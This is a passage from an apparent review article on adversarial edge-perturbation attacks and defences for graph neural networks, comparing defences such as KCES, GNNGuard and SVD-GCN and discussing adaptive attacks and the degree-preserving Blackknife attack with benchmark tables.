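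The score ignores the direction of the change, so a high score doesn't by itself mean that an edge is harmful. The two-node case suggests why the score can still help identify harmful edges. If removing an edge lowers the similarity from 0.9 to 0, the edge scores 13.5 when the labels differ but only 1.7 when they match. Jia and colleagues found that Metattack raised the scores on Cora and PubMed. On the attacked graphs, deleting high-scoring edges maintained or improved accuracy, while deleting low-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

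Their theory gives weaker support. It shows that the test error after removing an edge is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{GKC}}$ plus the square root of the edge's score, plus a small term. A higher score raises this limit, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that removing a high-scoring edge will help.

The table compares the defences when Metattack could change 25% of the edges. Figures are accuracy (%).

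| | Cora, no attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 83.7 | 53.1 | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| SVD-GCN | 78.2 | 61.9 | 66.3 | 82.8 |
| GNNGuard | 78.9 | 70.8 | 64.8 | 83.4 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 82.7 | 75.3 | 70.1 | 84.2 |
| KCES | 84.0 | 83.0 | 71.9 | 86.5 |

KCES did best on all three attacked graphs, and on PubMed it took about 6 seconds including training, compared with 415 for GNNGuard. But Jia and colleagues used validation data to choose the share of edges to delete, from 10% to 90%, and they didn't include a model that ignores edges altogether in the comparison. So it is unclear how much of the recovery comes from finding the harmful edges and how much from relying less on the graph. Metattack is also much older than KCES and wasn't designed to evade it, so these results don't show how KCES would do against edges chosen to evade its score.

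The defence in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (Wang, 2025) scores edges by the same distance as the SEA attack. SEA deletes the edges with the lowest scores, while the defence deletes the 20% with the highest. On Citeseer, attacks hardly changed accuracy on the pruned graph, but pruning had already lowered it from 68.4% to 66.2%, as much as the strongest attack lowered it on the unpruned graph. The test also added the attacker's edges after pruning, so it doesn't show whether pruning by this score would have removed them.

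### Edge traits against seven defences

The main evidence that the best edges to change depend on the defence comes from *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*. Before running any experiments, the study sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven to test, usually the most cited in each category. The seven were Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, GNNGuard, RGCN, ProGNN, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median, so a few extreme neighbours affect the result less.

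The study tested each defence against transferred attacks, which use edges selected by attacking an ordinary GCN, and adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defended model. Most earlier evaluations had used transferred attacks. The study covered both evasion and poisoning, with global budgets of up to 15% of the edges. For attacks on single nodes, the budget was up to twice the target's degree, and each data split had 120 targets with degrees from 1 to 25. The graphs were Citeseer and one listed as Cora ML, although its 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges match the usual version of Cora. Each defence was tuned for maximum robustness without losing accuracy on the clean graph.

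The study measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, so that the results would not depend on one budget. For global attacks, it counted only the area above the accuracy of a model that ignores edges, because below that level the defender would do better to discard the graph. Robustness was 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under transferred attacks. Under global attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. SVD-GCN did worst, with an accuracy below 24% on Cora ML at a budget of 2%.

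The study then measured five traits of the changes made by the strongest adaptive attacks: the nodes' degree, their closeness, the share of node pairs in the same class (homophily), the Jaccard similarity of the paired nodes' features, and the share of changes that were deletions. The table gives the main differences between defences.

| Victim | Traits of the changed edges |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | some features in common, but as few same-class pairs as on a GCN |
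| SVD-GCN | nodes with very high degree and closeness, more same-class pairs than on a GCN |
| GNNGuard | very similar features, slightly higher closeness, more same-class pairs, more deletions |
| Soft-Median-GDC | fairly similar features for single targets only, more same-class pairs, more deletions |
| GRAND | features at least as dissimilar as on a GCN, deletions unusually useful |

Feature similarity is a limited guide to whether two nodes share a class. Jaccard-GCN's filter forced attacks to use pairs of nodes with a feature in common, but those pairs belonged to different classes as often as before.

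Global attacks mostly followed the low-degree pattern on the other models, but not on SVD-GCN. Attacks on SVD-GCN also changed the strong patterns of the adjacency matrix more, and the weak ones less, than attacks on a GCN did. Even on an ordinary GCN, some effective attacks changed the strong patterns, which undermines the assumption behind SVD-GCN.

The GNNGuard result is harder to interpret because the averages combine added and deleted edges. An attacker who deletes a target's edges to similar neighbours of its own class raises both the average similarity and the share of same-class pairs. Attacks on GNNGuard used more deletions than most, so deletions could explain part of both increases, but not all, since most changes on every model, defended or not, were additions. Deletions mattered more in attacks on single targets than in global attacks.

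These differences affect which attack does the most damage. When the study also tested each global attack on the other models, the attack designed for the target model was the most damaging in 15 of 16 cases. The same pattern appeared on OGB-ARXIV, in a smaller test with one training run. A filter based on cosine similarity gave some protection against a transferred attack, but under an adaptive attack the filtered model did slightly worse than a plain GCN.

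### The benchmark's low error rates on GNNGuard

The results of the 2026 benchmark seem to differ. Ngo and colleagues found GNNGuard the most effective of the defences they tested on homophilous graphs. With one change per target on Cora, their seven attacks made GNNGuard misclassify 6.3% to 8.4% of targets in evasion and 6.9% to 10.3% in poisoning, compared with 13.2% to 32.1% and 15.5% to 33.5% for an undefended GCN.

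The two results are compatible because they assume different attackers. None of the seven attacks took GNNGuard into account. On Cora, the six that use a surrogate tend to choose dissimilar neighbours from other classes, which are the ones GNNGuard weakens. The benchmark therefore measures how GNNGuard performs against an attacker who doesn't know about it, whereas *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* measures how much damage an attacker who knows everything can do. Ngo and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks designed around a defence because, they argue, neither side usually knows the other's method.

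The low rates come from attacks with a budget of one change per target. With five changes in a poisoning attack, the rates on GNNGuard rose to between 19.5% and 28.4%.

Ngo and colleagues ran one attack, PR-BCD, directly on two other defended models, and the results were similar to those with its usual GCN surrogate. On RobustGCN, the direct attack was sometimes weaker. In an evasion attack on Cora with two changes per target, it flipped 49.3% of targets, while the surrogate version flipped 58.0%. Access to the defended model therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, and an attack that doesn't benefit from it is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

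A defence can also have a low error rate because it ignores the graph. On Chameleon, GNNGuard removed every edge, and every attack had a misclassification rate of zero. The benchmark targets only nodes that the victim model classifies correctly before the attack, so a model that ignores edges always gets a perfect score, however inaccurate it is. The earlier study avoids this problem by comparing accuracy with that of a model that uses only features.

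### Rewiring without changing the target's degree

Defenders can also look for attacked nodes instead of filtering edges. Many attacks add edges to their targets, so degree is an obvious warning sign. *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an evasion attack on heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of nodes or edges, such as papers linked to authors and subjects. To avoid this warning sign, the attack pairs every deleted edge with an added edge of the same type, so a target keeps its total degree and its number of edges of each type.

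In Blackknife, the attacker sees only the targets' own edges, their true labels and the features of the nodes involved, and never queries the victim model. Blackknife trains a surrogate model on this partial view and uses its gradients to choose which node pairs to change. It also penalises new neighbours that are less similar to the target than the old ones, and changes that a classifier trained to detect rewired neighbourhoods would flag.

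Gao and colleagues compared Blackknife with three other attacks on five victim models and three graphs, allowing each attack the same number of edge changes. Blackknife had the highest success rate in 41 of 45 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of targets flipped on one victim, HGT, with up to three rewirings per target.

| Graph | No defence | Similarity filter | Structural detector |
|---|---|---|---|
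| ACM (papers) | 84.3 | 83.3 | 64.7 |
| DBLP (authors) | 69.0 | 68.2 | 51.0 |
| IMDB (films) | 63.0 | 54.2 | 44.8 |

The share of targets flipped by random rewiring was 24 to 53 percentage points lower than the share flipped by Blackknife, so the choice of neighbours matters even when their number stays the same. For example, node 4 in the eight-node graph still has one neighbour after the two changes that flipped its prediction earlier, adding edge 4-6 and deleting edge 4-1.

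A node's normal degree is therefore no evidence that its neighbourhood is intact. But only the targets' degrees are guaranteed to stay the same. In the example, node 1's degree falls from 4 to 3 and node 6's rises from 2 to 3, so a defender with a copy of the original graph could still notice those changes.

A test on the whole graph's degree distribution would probably miss an attack on a single target, even if the attack did not keep degrees constant. ACM has 11,252 nodes, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that Hussain and colleagues used would detect a shift only if it affected about 200 of them. An ordinary attack that adds six edges to one target changes the degrees of only seven nodes. Gao and colleagues show clear shifts for the other attacks, but they pool the degrees of many targets attacked one at a time, so no single altered graph would show those shifts. Keeping degrees constant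 matters most when a defender monitors individual nodes or when an attacker changes many targets at once.

Defences can still use evidence other than degree. The structural detector reduced Blackknife's success rate by 18 to 20 points on all three graphs, although the targets' degrees had not changed. The similarity filter had little effect on ACM and DBLP. One likely reason is that the experiment allowed new edges only to the 5% of candidates most similar to the target's existing neighbours. Gao and colleagues don't test a version that can change the targets' degrees, so we don't know how much keeping them fixed weakens the attack.

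### Judging a criterion on a defended model

The benchmark's results on GRAND show how much a defence can change the ranking of attacks. GRAND trains on many copies of the graph's features, each with some features randomly set to zero, and averages over neighbourhoods of several sizes. The table gives the percentage of Cora targets misclassified after poisoning attacks with five changes.

| Attack | GCN | GNNGuard | GRAND |
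|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 34.7 | 19.5 | 66.1 |
| PGD | 58.5 | 22.0 | 35.7 |
| Nettack | 63.1 | 28.4 | 54.3 |
| GOttack | 63.2 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| FGA | 65.1 | 24.8 | 42.0 |

L1D-RND, the simple baseline that attaches targets to hubs, is the weakest of these attacks on the GCN and GNNGuard but the strongest on GRAND. GOttack nearly matches the best attack on the GCN but is the weakest on GRAND. Testing on only one model can therefore make a selection criterion look poor when it works well on another.

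It is unclear why the baseline succeeds on GRAND. Averaging over several steps may give a hub's wider neighbourhood more influence. Another possible reason is that about half of the baseline's changes are deletions, which the earlier study found unusually useful against GRAND. The benchmark's ablation contains duplicated figures and cannot separate these explanations.

A criterion that does badly against a defended model may therefore still work well against a different one. Testers can check this by reporting how many of the chosen edges the defence removed or weakened. If a Jaccard filter deletes nearly all of them, the test shows how well the filter works but almost nothing about the harm the edges would have done without it. If most of the edges survive and the predictions still don't change, the criterion is more likely to be the problem.

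The same caution applies to claims that a defence works. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* provides a collection of its altered graphs that testers can use as a minimum check on a new defence. A defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust, but one that passes on all of them may still not be robust. For example, SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs made to attack it, yet the attacks designed for SVD-GCN did more damage than those on any other defence in the study.
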